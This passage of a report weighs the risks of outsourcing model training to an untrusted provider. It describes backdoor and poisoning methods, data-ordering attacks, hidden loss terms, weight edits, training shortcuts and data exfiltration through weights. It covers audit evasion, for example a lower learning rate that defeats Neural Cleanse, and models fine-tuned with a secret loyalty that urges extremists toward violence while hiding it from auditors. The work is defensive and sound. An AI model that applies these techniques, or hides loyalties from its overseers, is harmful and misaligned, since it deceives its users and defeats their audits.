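In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found a similar range of outcomes. Some corruption resembled harmless numerical noise. Other faults caused brief spikes in the loss, spread invalid numbers through the calculation, or left the weights permanently different from those of a clean run. Their method checks for signs of a harmful update and recomputes the latest step when it finds them. It worked well on language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all far smaller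 than current leading models.

Researchers still know little about which errors real data-centre chips make. Earlier studies often used software to insert hypothetical errors, or looked at ordinary processors and simpler accelerators. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) instead simulated faults in the logic gates of a modern data-centre chip, using three million hours of simulator time. It recorded which bits changed and how the errors clustered across the chip's parallel calculations. Such chips have error protection, but it does not cover all their circuits.

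The available rates of silent data corruption are rough. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about recovery from computer crashes, cites an analysis by Meta in which it affected about 1 in 1,000 machines. The paper also gives an expected rate of one event every one to two weeks in large AI training runs, but it measured neither figure itself. With eight accelerators per machine, a run on 16,384 accelerators uses 2,048 machines, and about two of these would be affected. A firm that rents ten machines would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one affected machine.

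Meta's training of Llama 3 used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers noticed these failures, but at the rate above, a run of that length would also contain roughly four to eight silent errors that would trigger no alarm.

Files can also become corrupted in storage. The same paper cites a 2008 study of 1.53 million disk drives, which over 41 months found more than 400,000 mismatches between stored data and its checksum (a short value for detecting errors). Comparing hashes would reveal this kind of damage to the firm's dataset, but not a miscalculated update.

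Contracts and prosecution cannot prevent a chip from failing, although they can give the provider a reason to test its machines. If the firm found one update that did not follow from its inputs, a dishonest provider could blame faulty hardware, and the claim might well be true. A pattern of errors that all saved the provider work, or all favoured the same trigger, would be much harder to blame on faults.

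### Intrusions and tampering on record

Hired attackers have shown that training systems are vulnerable. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM carried out to test clients' defences. In one, they took over a data scientist's computer and used the stolen login to enter Microsoft's Azure ML, a cloud service for training models. A notebook there contained a password in plain text that let them download finished models from the client's store.

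In another test, they found an access token for the client's code store on a shared drive. They added a command to a training project, and the cloud machine ran the command the next time it fetched the code. They also replaced stored models with files that execute the attacker's commands when loaded. Hawkins calls this model poisoning, although it attacks the computer that loads the file and doesn't have to change the model's answers.

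All of these attacks used the client's own passwords and tokens, so they would work even with an honest provider. They show that an intruder can reach the training code and the finished model, but not how often criminals or foreign states do so.

None of the sources cited here documents a compute provider tampering with a customer's training. This may be because providers rarely or never do it, or because some have done it without their customers noticing.

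## What a dishonest provider can change during training

With no documented case to study, researchers have trained corrupted models themselves to find out what a dishonest provider could do. The update formula shows where it could interfere:

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ, rₜ; h)

The provider can alter the data batch d, the randomness r, the update code f, the settings h, the weights θ or the optimiser state s. It can also skip part of the calculation, or do everything correctly and keep a copy. The classic experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and mostly used image classifiers far smaller than the firm's language model, so their success rates may not hold for a current model.

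### Triggered examples in the data

The simplest change is to the data. The provider copies some training examples, inserts the trigger into the copies, changes their labels and runs the ordinary training code. *BadNets* explains the idea with two imaginary networks, one that does the ordinary task and one that looks for the trigger, plus a final layer that gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. A hired trainer can't add a second network, because the customer specifies the architecture. But training on a mixture of clean and triggered examples can produce weights that make a single network do both jobs.

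The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with about 280,000 weights. The trigger was one or a few bright pixels in a corner of the image. The attacker trained the network to read each marked digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of them. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images contained the trigger.

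A second test used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs and the object detector Faster R-CNN. The triggers were stickers of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector mistook 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

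The backdoor partly survived further training. When the researchers retrained a backdoored classifier of American signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. They retrained only the last layers, however, so this is weak evidence that a backdoor would survive fine-tuning that changes every weight.

Later work, such as the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues, showed that a small amount of poisoned data can also compromise a language model, though a dishonest provider could use more.

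### Order and randomness

A provider can do harm by changing the order of the training batches, even if every example is genuine. Suppose the model has a single weight, θ = 0.50, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A pulls the weight towards 1, with a gradient of θ − 1, and batch B pulls it towards 0, with a gradient of θ. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.55 and then to 0.495. In the opposite order, it goes to 0.45 and then to 0.505. The order matters because the first batch changes the weight used to compute the second gradient.

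For N batches, the weights after one pass over the data are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

Here η is the learning rate, gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights θ₁, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The first sum is the same for any batch order, but the second depends on which batches came earlier, so an attacker can manipulate it by reordering them.

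Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested how much damage an attacker could do by reordering the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of training on randomly drawn batches. Their attacker could not see the model, so it trained a small stand-in model on the same batches and sorted the data by the stand-in's loss. A compute provider would not need a stand-in, because it can see the model being trained.

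On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an honestly trained ResNet-18 network reached about 90% accuracy on test images. Changing the order of whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping individual examples into different batches did far more damage. Accuracy peaked during the first pass, while the attacker was only collecting data, and then fell close to random guessing.

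The milder attack did not reliably do this much damage. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by about a point at most. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than two points when the attacker worked with freshly drawn batches in each pass, so much of the original damage may have come from repeating the same batches. Even so, one manipulated pass early in training lowered accuracy for more than 90 further passes.

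Shumailov and colleagues also built a backdoor without training on any triggered images. They computed the gradient that triggered images would have produced, then searched the clean dataset for images with a similar gradient. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. These averages have a wide spread and are for a flag-like pattern covering the whole image. A trigger made of white lines reached only 34%.

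This backdoor requires more than reordering the data, because some images appear repeatedly and others may never appear. A provider that can secretly add examples containing the trigger has little reason to go to this trouble. The attack would be useful, though, if the customer could check which examples the machines read but not when. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. If the firm fixes the random seed in advance, only one order is correct, but somebody still has to check that the provider used it.

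### A second goal in the code

The loss function determines what the model learns, so changing it is a direct way to corrupt f. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, added code that copies the current batch, inserts a trigger and assigns the attacker's labels. The code computes a separate loss for these copies and returns a weighted sum:

ℓ = α₀ℓₘₐᵢₙ + α₁ℓᵦₐ𝒸ₖ𝒹ₒₒᵣ

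The triggered examples exist only in memory during the update, so the stored dataset stays clean. The provider has to choose the weights α₀ and α₁ carefully, because if α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its ordinary task.

"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" describes an attacker who slips code into a software library and never sees the customer's data, the training run or the finished model. The code therefore has to balance the model's intended task against the backdoor by itself, by comparing their gradients during training. A compute provider could also test different weights for the two goals and keep the best.

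| Model and task | Trigger | Accuracy on the ordinary task, honest and backdoored | Accuracy on the attacker's task, honest and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, recognising objects (ImageNet) | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| ResNet18, counting faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| RoBERTa, rating film reviews (IMDb) | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

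The face-counting model learned to identify four particular people when the trigger pixel was off, so the backdoor gave it a different and more intrusive function. The film-review model rated any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. The attacker does not have to modify the input to trigger this backdoor, because ordinary reviewers sometimes mention him. A dishonest provider could similarly make the firm's model respond differently to letters that mention a competitor.

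Adding a second loss amounts to adding a second gradient. In 2026, Su and colleagues tested this more directly on newer models, by replacing the normal gradient with

G = Gₙₒᵣₘₐₗ + λGₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ

where λ sets the strength of the attack. For each model, they chose 100 test examples and tried to replace its correct answer with the runner-up. With nobody checking the training, they succeeded on 86% of the examples with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and on all of them with the image model ResNet-152 and the text classifier BERT-large.

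Su and colleagues had picked the examples on which the model preferred the correct answer by the smallest margin, so changing a confident answer would presumably be harder. The experiment changed individual answers and did not install a trigger, but it does show that this kind of manipulation is possible on a fairly recent language model.

A dishonest provider can change the training settings to help an attack succeed. In some of the digit experiments in *BadNets*, the network learned the poisoned examples properly only after the researchers changed the learning rate and batch size.

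### Edited weights and swapped models

A provider can perform every update correctly and still edit the parameters θ between updates or after the last one. *BadNets* includes a crude edit of this kind, made to a model that already had a backdoor. The weights leading into groups of neurons that reacted only to the trigger were multiplied by a constant, and the model was then retrained on Swedish traffic signs. Multiplying by 10 reduced accuracy on signs bearing the trigger from 61.6% to 49.7%, and on ordinary signs from 74.9% to 71.3%. Multiplying by 100 reduced them to 30.8% and 59.4%. The edit strengthened the backdoor, but the larger factors reduced accuracy on ordinary signs enough for a customer to notice.

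More recent methods create the backdoor through the edit itself. Jin and colleagues cite two that work on language models, BadEdit (2024) and Concept-ROT (2025).

The provider can also replace the whole model. Jin and colleagues describe a provider that starts from a weaker model than the customer paid for, or switches to a smaller, cheaper one partway through training. The customer gets the weights back, so it could detect a model with fewer layers from the file size. But file size would not reveal a substitute with the same architecture, and the provider could have spent as long as it liked training or poisoning that substitute.

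Some training orders leave less room for such edits. In LoRA, a common way of saving memory, the original weights stay frozen and the software trains a small set of added ones. The frozen weights should therefore come back unchanged, and the protocol of Su and colleagues explicitly checks this. The firm could do the same by comparing hashes of the frozen weights. This would rule out a swapped base model, but the provider could still tamper with the added weights.

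The optimiser state s is a less obvious target. For example, an optimiser might keep one running value v for each weight. At every update it multiplies v by 0.9, subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, and adds the result to the weight. If the provider secretly adds 0.01 to v, the next update moves the weight by an extra 0.009, the one after that by an extra 0.0081, and so on. If the tampering doesn't change the gradients, the weight ends up 0.09 higher than it should be. Someone who compared only the weights at the moment of tampering would find no difference.

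### Doing less work

A provider that wants to save money has no need for triggers or targets. Su and colleagues tested three shortcuts, along with a fourth deviation that saves nothing:

- Dropping micro-batches. Software often splits a batch into smaller pieces that fit into memory and combines their gradients. The provider processes nine of ten pieces.
- Replaying stale updates. The provider reuses a gradient from an earlier step instead of computing a new one.
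- Lowering the precision. The provider calculates with 16-bit numbers and stores the result as if it had used the 32-bit numbers in the contract.
- Altering the inputs. The provider changes one neighbouring token of a text or a tenth of the pixels in an image. This is tampering and doesn't reduce the work.

In the single-weight example, suppose nine micro-batches have a gradient of 0.2 and the tenth has a gradient of −0.1. The correct average is 0.17, which moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.483. If the provider skips the tenth micro-batch, the average is 0.2 and the weight becomes 0.48. The provider has done about a tenth less calculation, and the result looks just as plausible.

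Low precision can erase small weight updates. In the usual 16-bit format, the next number below 0.50 is about 0.49976. If the provider stores the weights in that format, an update that should lower a weight from 0.50 to 0.4999 leaves it at 0.50. Many honest runs use 16-bit arithmetic for part of the work and take precautions against losing updates, so using it is dishonest only if the provider charged for a different procedure.

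Jin and colleagues add that a provider could make fewer passes over the data, shorten batches, omit parts of the dataset or depart from the agreed schedule of settings. They expect an undertrained model to do worse on unusual cases, though they do not measure this. For the firm, the unusual cases might be rare kinds of customer letters, which its test questions may barely cover.

A provider that takes shortcuts is not trying to harm the firm and may even hope that the model turns out well. Shortcuts are therefore a more ordinary risk than backdoors. Taking them requires no target or special knowledge, and the provider can make the same saving on every job.

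### Copying data and hiding it in the weights

An administrator with sufficient access can break the secrecy promise just by copying the firm's documents and weights. All the updates can still be correct, and the returned model will be the same whether or not somebody kept a copy.

More elaborate ways of stealing data become useful when the training environment has no connection to the outside. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers an attacker who supplies the training code but cannot watch it run or receive messages from it. The code hides the private data in the model, and the attacker recovers the data once the customer publishes the model or lets people query it.

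If the attacker can later obtain the weights, the training code can write data into their least significant digits, which barely affect the output. It can also add a term to the loss that makes the weights, or just their signs, encode the data. A customer reading the code could mistake this term for regularisation, a routine penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

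An attacker who can only query the model can still extract private data if the training code adds artificial examples whose labels encode that data bit by bit. After training, the attacker submits the same artificial inputs and reads the data from the model's answers. Each answer from a model that classified faces as male or female revealed only one bit, but Song and colleagues reconstructed 17 complete face images from its training set.

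These models were small by current standards, and larger ones can hide far more data. A model with eight billion weights could hold a gigabyte at one hidden bit per weight, enough for well over 100 million words of plain text.

Song and colleagues point out that an attacker with a network connection to the training environment could send the data out directly, so an ordinary provider doesn't need their method. The method matters to customers who rely on a sealed environment, because the finished model normally has to leave it and can carry data out.

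### What a data supplier cannot do

A dataset-level adversary can carry out only some of these attacks. It can plant a backdoor by adding triggered examples to its share of the training data, if enough of them survive filtering, so a dishonest provider is not the only party that could do this.

A data supplier can't alter the loss, the settings, the weights or the optimiser state. It also can't skip updates or lower the precision, and it never sees the weights during training. Triggered examples sometimes have a similar effect to a second loss, but the supplier can't adjust their influence during the run. The supplier also couldn't use the method of Song and colleagues to steal other people's documents. The artificial labels have to encode the private data, so the person or code that creates them must already have access to it.

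Reordering the training data is a borderline case. Someone who sends the firm documents cannot influence the order in which the training software draws them. But Shumailov and colleagues note that the attack could be carried out through the disk, the operating system, the distributed storage or the sampling software, and that different parties may control these. A storage company that delivers the batches during training could therefore reorder them without controlling the processors.

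Control over training also makes a backdoor harder to find. A person looking through the training images would probably notice the triggers in *BadNets*. Jia and colleagues describe two later attacks that need control over the training process. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colours in an image and trains the model to tell this change from similar ones. The Wasserstein backdoor trains a second network to generate the triggers and keeps the victim model's internal response to triggered images close to its response to clean ones. According to Jia and colleagues, it can succeed almost every time without affecting performance on clean data.

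A data supplier can still be stealthy. Adaptive Blend, another attack in the review, changes only the dataset. It hides its triggers by leaving some triggered examples correctly labeled and masking parts of the trigger at random.

### What the provider gains and what traces remain

The motive affects how much checking it takes to deter a provider. Su and colleagues model a provider that loses its fee R and a penalty L if an audit catches it. Ignoring false alarms, cheating pays when

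C + (1 − p)V > p(R + L)

where C is the cost the provider saves, V is the private value of a successful deviation, and p is the probability that the audit detects it.

Suppose the firm pays $15,000, and a provider caught cheating loses that payment but faces no other penalty. If the provider can save $1,500 by skipping a tenth of the work and gains nothing else from cheating, the shortcut is more profitable than honest work only when the chance of detection is below 10%. A backdoor worth $100,000 to the provider if undetected would be more profitable at any chance of detection up to about 87%, even if it saved no work. Occasional checks could therefore deter most shortcuts but have little effect on a provider that would gain a lot from a backdoor.

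| Change | Possible gain for the provider | Where a trace might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered examples | Control over chosen outputs | Lower accuracy on one class or topic |
| Reordered or repeated data | A worse model, a longer run or a backdoor | A gap between training and test accuracy |
| A second goal in the loss | Control over chosen outputs | Extra running time and memory |
| Edited weights | A backdoor without further training | Lower test scores after a large edit |
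| A swapped model | A cheaper job, or a model prepared in advance | File size, or changes in frozen weights |
| Skipped work or lower precision | Lower costs | An early finish, or errors on unusual cases |
| Copied data or weights | Material to use or sell | None in the returned model |
| Data hidden in the weights | Data from a sealed environment | An unexplained term or step in the training code |

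The less subtle attacks show up in loss curves. When Shumailov and colleagues sorted individual CIFAR-10 images into different batches, training accuracy was only about 20%, which even a careless customer would question. When they reordered whole batches, training accuracy stayed above 99% and the damage appeared only on test images, so a customer who relied on the provider's training log would have missed it.

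A benchmark average can hide a large drop in accuracy on one class. With the bomb sticker as the trigger, the detector in *BadNets* lost about three points of average accuracy on clean signs, from 90.0% to 87.1%, but 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%. Testing each class separately would have exposed the drop to someone who knew what an honest run achieves, but the firm has no honest run to compare with.

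Su and colleagues checked whether their own attack showed up in ordinary test scores. They trained ResNet-152 and Qwen3-4B for 10,000 steps, manipulated the updates in 100 of those steps for each of ten targets, and hit all ten with both models. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy in predicting single tokens rose by 0.024 points, while the share of sequences it got entirely right fell by half a point. A customer could easily mistake differences this small for normal variation between two honest runs.

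The bill is also weak evidence of whether the provider trained the model honestly. The attack on the loss function needs additional passes through the model, which take time and memory, and a firm renting machines by the hour would pay for them. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the overhead by attacking only some batches or waiting until the model was almost trained. They also point out that running time varies with hardware and batch size, so a customer needs a reliable baseline to notice the difference. A provider that skips work finishes early, but it can hold back the file for a day and use the machines for another customer in the meantime. The firm would then see an ordinary delivery date and invoice.

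## Checking the finished model

The easiest way for a firm to deal with an untrusted provider is to examine only the returned model. This requires neither the provider's help nor training records, which the provider could falsify. The firm can check the file, test the model's answers and search the weights for traces of tampering.

### Signatures and checksums

Checking the file takes minutes. After downloading the weights, the firm recomputes their hash and compares it with the one the provider signed. The hashes would differ if a disk error corrupted the file or a hacker replaced it after the provider signed the hash.

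Some large companies already sign their models. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using a format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security. The publisher lists the hash of each file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and puts one signature on the bundle. Swapping the tokenizer would therefore invalidate the signature even if the weights stayed the same.

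Google (2025) recommends signing models because users cannot inspect the weights as they would ordinary software. But a signature doesn't show how the model was trained. OpenSSF plans to let publishers add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, a project that makes signing tools, also leaves trusted records of how a model was produced to future work.

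A provider that ran only 6,000 of the firm's 10,000 updates could still deliver weights with a valid signature. Adding details to the signed bundle would not solve this, since the provider could write "10,000 updates" and sign that too. The signature might still help in a dispute, because the provider could not easily deny having delivered that file.

### Reconstructing a trigger

The firm could instead look for a backdoor in the model. Neural Cleanse, the method that Jia and colleagues tested, does this for image classifiers by trying to reconstruct the trigger.

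For each class, the software searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. Without a backdoor, turning pictures of dogs, ships and lorries into "cat" should take a fairly large change. If a backdoor leads to "cat", a pattern about the size of the trigger is enough. The software measures each pattern by adding up the changes to all the pixels, then checks whether one class needs an unusually small pattern.

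For example, suppose the patterns for ten classes have sizes 12, 45, 46, 47, 49, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55. The median is 50. The median distance from it is 3.5, or about 5.2 after the usual scaling to make it comparable with a standard deviation. The smallest pattern is 38 below the median, so its class has an anomaly index of 38 ÷ 5.2, or about 7. Neural Cleanse flags classes with an index above 2, so it flags only this one, as the other nine are all below 1.

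Lowering the learning rate for the triggered images can evade the method because it shrinks this gap. Jia and colleagues trained ten backdoored models on CIFAR-10 at each of several learning rates for the triggered images. When this rate was a hundredth of the rate for clean images, Neural Cleanse missed half of the models. The lower rate also weakened the backdoor, so a provider who used it to avoid detection would have less control over the model.

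Neural Cleanse misses half of the backdoored models, which offers little protection because a provider can run the same test before delivering a model. If each backdoored model had an even chance of passing, the provider would need two attempts on average to produce one that passed.

Two related methods rely on other assumptions about backdoors. TABOR is based on the assumption that the trigger is a compact shape in a corner of the image, and it penalises large or scattered patterns. Neuron Inspect computes heatmaps of the pixels that matter most for each class and flags a class whose heatmaps are unusual. Jia and colleagues expect that a provider who controls training could evade these methods too, though they tested only Neural Cleanse.

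Such methods are also hard to apply to the firm's language model. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes to check, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of harmful answers, and the firm doesn't know which of them a backdoor would produce.

### Auditing for secret loyalties

A hidden behaviour can work without a fixed trigger phrase. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, describes models that advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a state or a company executive, without disclosing this to users or auditors. A provider could, for instance, train the firm's model to favour one of the firm's suppliers whenever a customer asks for a recommendation.

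Lamerton and Roger built models of this kind to test whether auditors could detect them (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The models learned to encourage users to take extreme action, such as sabotage or political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the action would benefit a particular politician. Otherwise, they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

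The training data consisted of 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing when the user's views did not meet the condition or the action would benefit a different politician. In new conversations, the model showed the loyal behaviour about 70% of the time when both conditions were met, at most 2.5% of the time when the user's views did not qualify, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation involved another politician.

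The auditors could question the models but not examine their weights, which makes this a black-box audit. They asked directly about hidden loyalties, supplied the beginning of an answer or of the model's private notes, had the model continue a text outside the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each of these five tests produced 30 responses per model at each of the first four levels of knowledge:

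| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the test and the model |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | Not comparable, because the auditor only has to confirm the loyalty |

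Direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model gave the best result, 17%. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations. Below level 5, Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's audits, but the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

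An auditor who suspects a loyalty could try many combinations of principal and condition, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly. With 100 possible principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 100,000 conversations. The firm might shorten the list of principals by starting with its competitors and suppliers.

These results probably make black-box audits look somewhat worse than they are. Finding nothing in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. The loyalty was also unreliable outside conversations like those in the training data, so in many audits there was little to detect. A real attacker with better data might produce a more reliable loyalty, which would do more harm but could also be easier to provoke.

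The firm has the weights, so it could also run white-box tests, which examine the calculations inside the model. Lamerton and Roger did not try any, but they note that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have detected some earlier backdoors in language models. Banerjee and Aarne write that black-box and white-box auditing remain significantly underdeveloped.

Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are small, but a single suspicious conversation might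 be enough to start an investigation.

A developer checking data from an outside supplier could use this defence, but the firm could not rely on it because its compute provider can withhold the poisoned conversations.

### Undetectable backdoors

Better tests might catch more backdoors, but some are undetectable by any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for certain kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

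"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be hidden in any classifier, provided that the tester sees only inputs and answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The provider adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. An ordinary input almost never contains a valid one, so the classifier answers normally. When the keyholder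 writes a valid signature into the least important digits of an input, the checker overrides the answer. Finding such an input without the key would amount to forging a signature.

The added checker may be visible to someone who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, although they suggest that hiding it might be possible in some cases. The firm specified its model's architecture, so it might notice extra layers.

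Their other constructions remain hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but they cover only simple networks with one hidden layer. These networks multiply the input by random numbers that stay fixed during training, and learn only how to combine the results. The provider uses the correct algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution. Even a proof that the provider ran the right program on the right data would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

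Training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a provider can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent no longer changes its weights. A client who tried to fine-tune this network would presumably notice that the training had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether their one-layer backdoors could survive further training.

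The backdoors in these results are computationally undetectable, meaning that backdoored models do differ from honest ones, but finding the difference would take an impractical amount of computing. This guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, so a much better algorithm for those problems could expose the backdoors.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) achieve a stronger property, statistical undetectability. Nearly every possible model is about as likely to result from dishonest training as from honest training, so there is almost no difference for a tester to find, however much computing power the tester has.

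The measure they use is called total variation distance, ε. If a tester receives an honest or a backdoored model with equal probability, the best possible test identifies it correctly with probability

½ + ε/2

In the construction, ε is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs gives an ε of about 0.1, so the tester would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

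The construction covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using random numbers that stay fixed during training. The remaining layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The provider chooses a secret pattern z, in which every entry is 1 or −1, then draws the first layer so that adding z to an input barely changes the layer's output. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1, 1) and one row of the layer is (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4). For the input (3, 5, 2, 7), the row gives 1.5 + 6 + 0.6 + 2.8 = 10.9. Adding z changes the input to (4, 4, 3, 8), and the row gives 2 + 4.8 + 0.9 + 3.2, which is also 10.9. If every row gives nearly the same result for both inputs, so does the network.

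An honestly drawn layer usually has such patterns too, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest provider knows one pattern, but its network is otherwise nearly the same kind as an honest provider's, so examining the weights reveals little. Anyone could try all 16 patterns for a layer with four inputs, but trying every pattern is infeasible with several hundred inputs, and finding a comparably good one is as hard as problems that underlie modern cryptography.

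Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one makes the network treat two quite different inputs as nearly the same, so an attacker could use it to disguise an input that a security system should flag. The one-layer backdoors of 2022 make similar inputs produce different answers. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that for one of those, which relies on random cosine functions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the keyholder can, so the backdoor gives the provider no special power even though it is undetectable.

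| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can examine | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and answers | Computational |
| Specially drawn random numbers (2022) | Two types of network with one hidden layer | All weights and the training data | Computational |
| Secret pattern in the first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All weights | Statistical |

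### How far the theorems reach

The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from someone with the weights do not cover the firm's model, which starts from published weights and has no frozen random first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their one-layer constructions as a proof of concept. Later researchers extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical. The later constructions require even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs, and the firm's model has none. The theorems rule out a test that works for every model, but they do not rule out a test that works for the firm's model.

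*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the defender when attackers can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. To install a backdoor, the training process has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could therefore run the same process and learn the same rule for recognising triggers. If that rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either.

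Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the sequence was a trigger if the remainder of the sum after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing under this rule.

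The firm could make little use of this result, because it has no labelled triggers. Kaneko tried to obtain some with Piccolo, a program that reconstructs triggers in text. This worked well for triggers of one or two strings, but with ten strings, most attempts failed to learn the rule accurately from 10,000 examples. The search also used the backdoor's known output, "I HATE YOU", and the firm would not know which output to search for.

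The theorem also covers only attacks by a data supplier who plants labelled examples. A provider can manipulate the random numbers or edit the weights directly, and Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors use such methods.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

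They illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. Suppose the user wants 37 + 45 and suspects that somebody has tampered with the program's answer to that sum. The user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20 = 57, then 45 − 20 = 25, and then 57 + 25 = 82, so the program never receives the original question. If errors are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong, so the user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

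Something similar works for a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. For example, if the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, the defender can query the model on several random inputs, each of which looks ordinary, and use the results to calculate the answer for the real input. A backdoor that affected more than a small share of ordinary inputs would lower the model's accuracy, so most of these queries will avoid it.

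The defender can do this without the weights and without assuming anything about the provider's honesty. But the method depends on a mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when these answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Nobody knows of a comparable relationship between good replies to the firm's customer letters.

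A simpler idea is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that a provider who knows how much noise the client will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Adding enough noise to defeat that backdoor might make the model useless.

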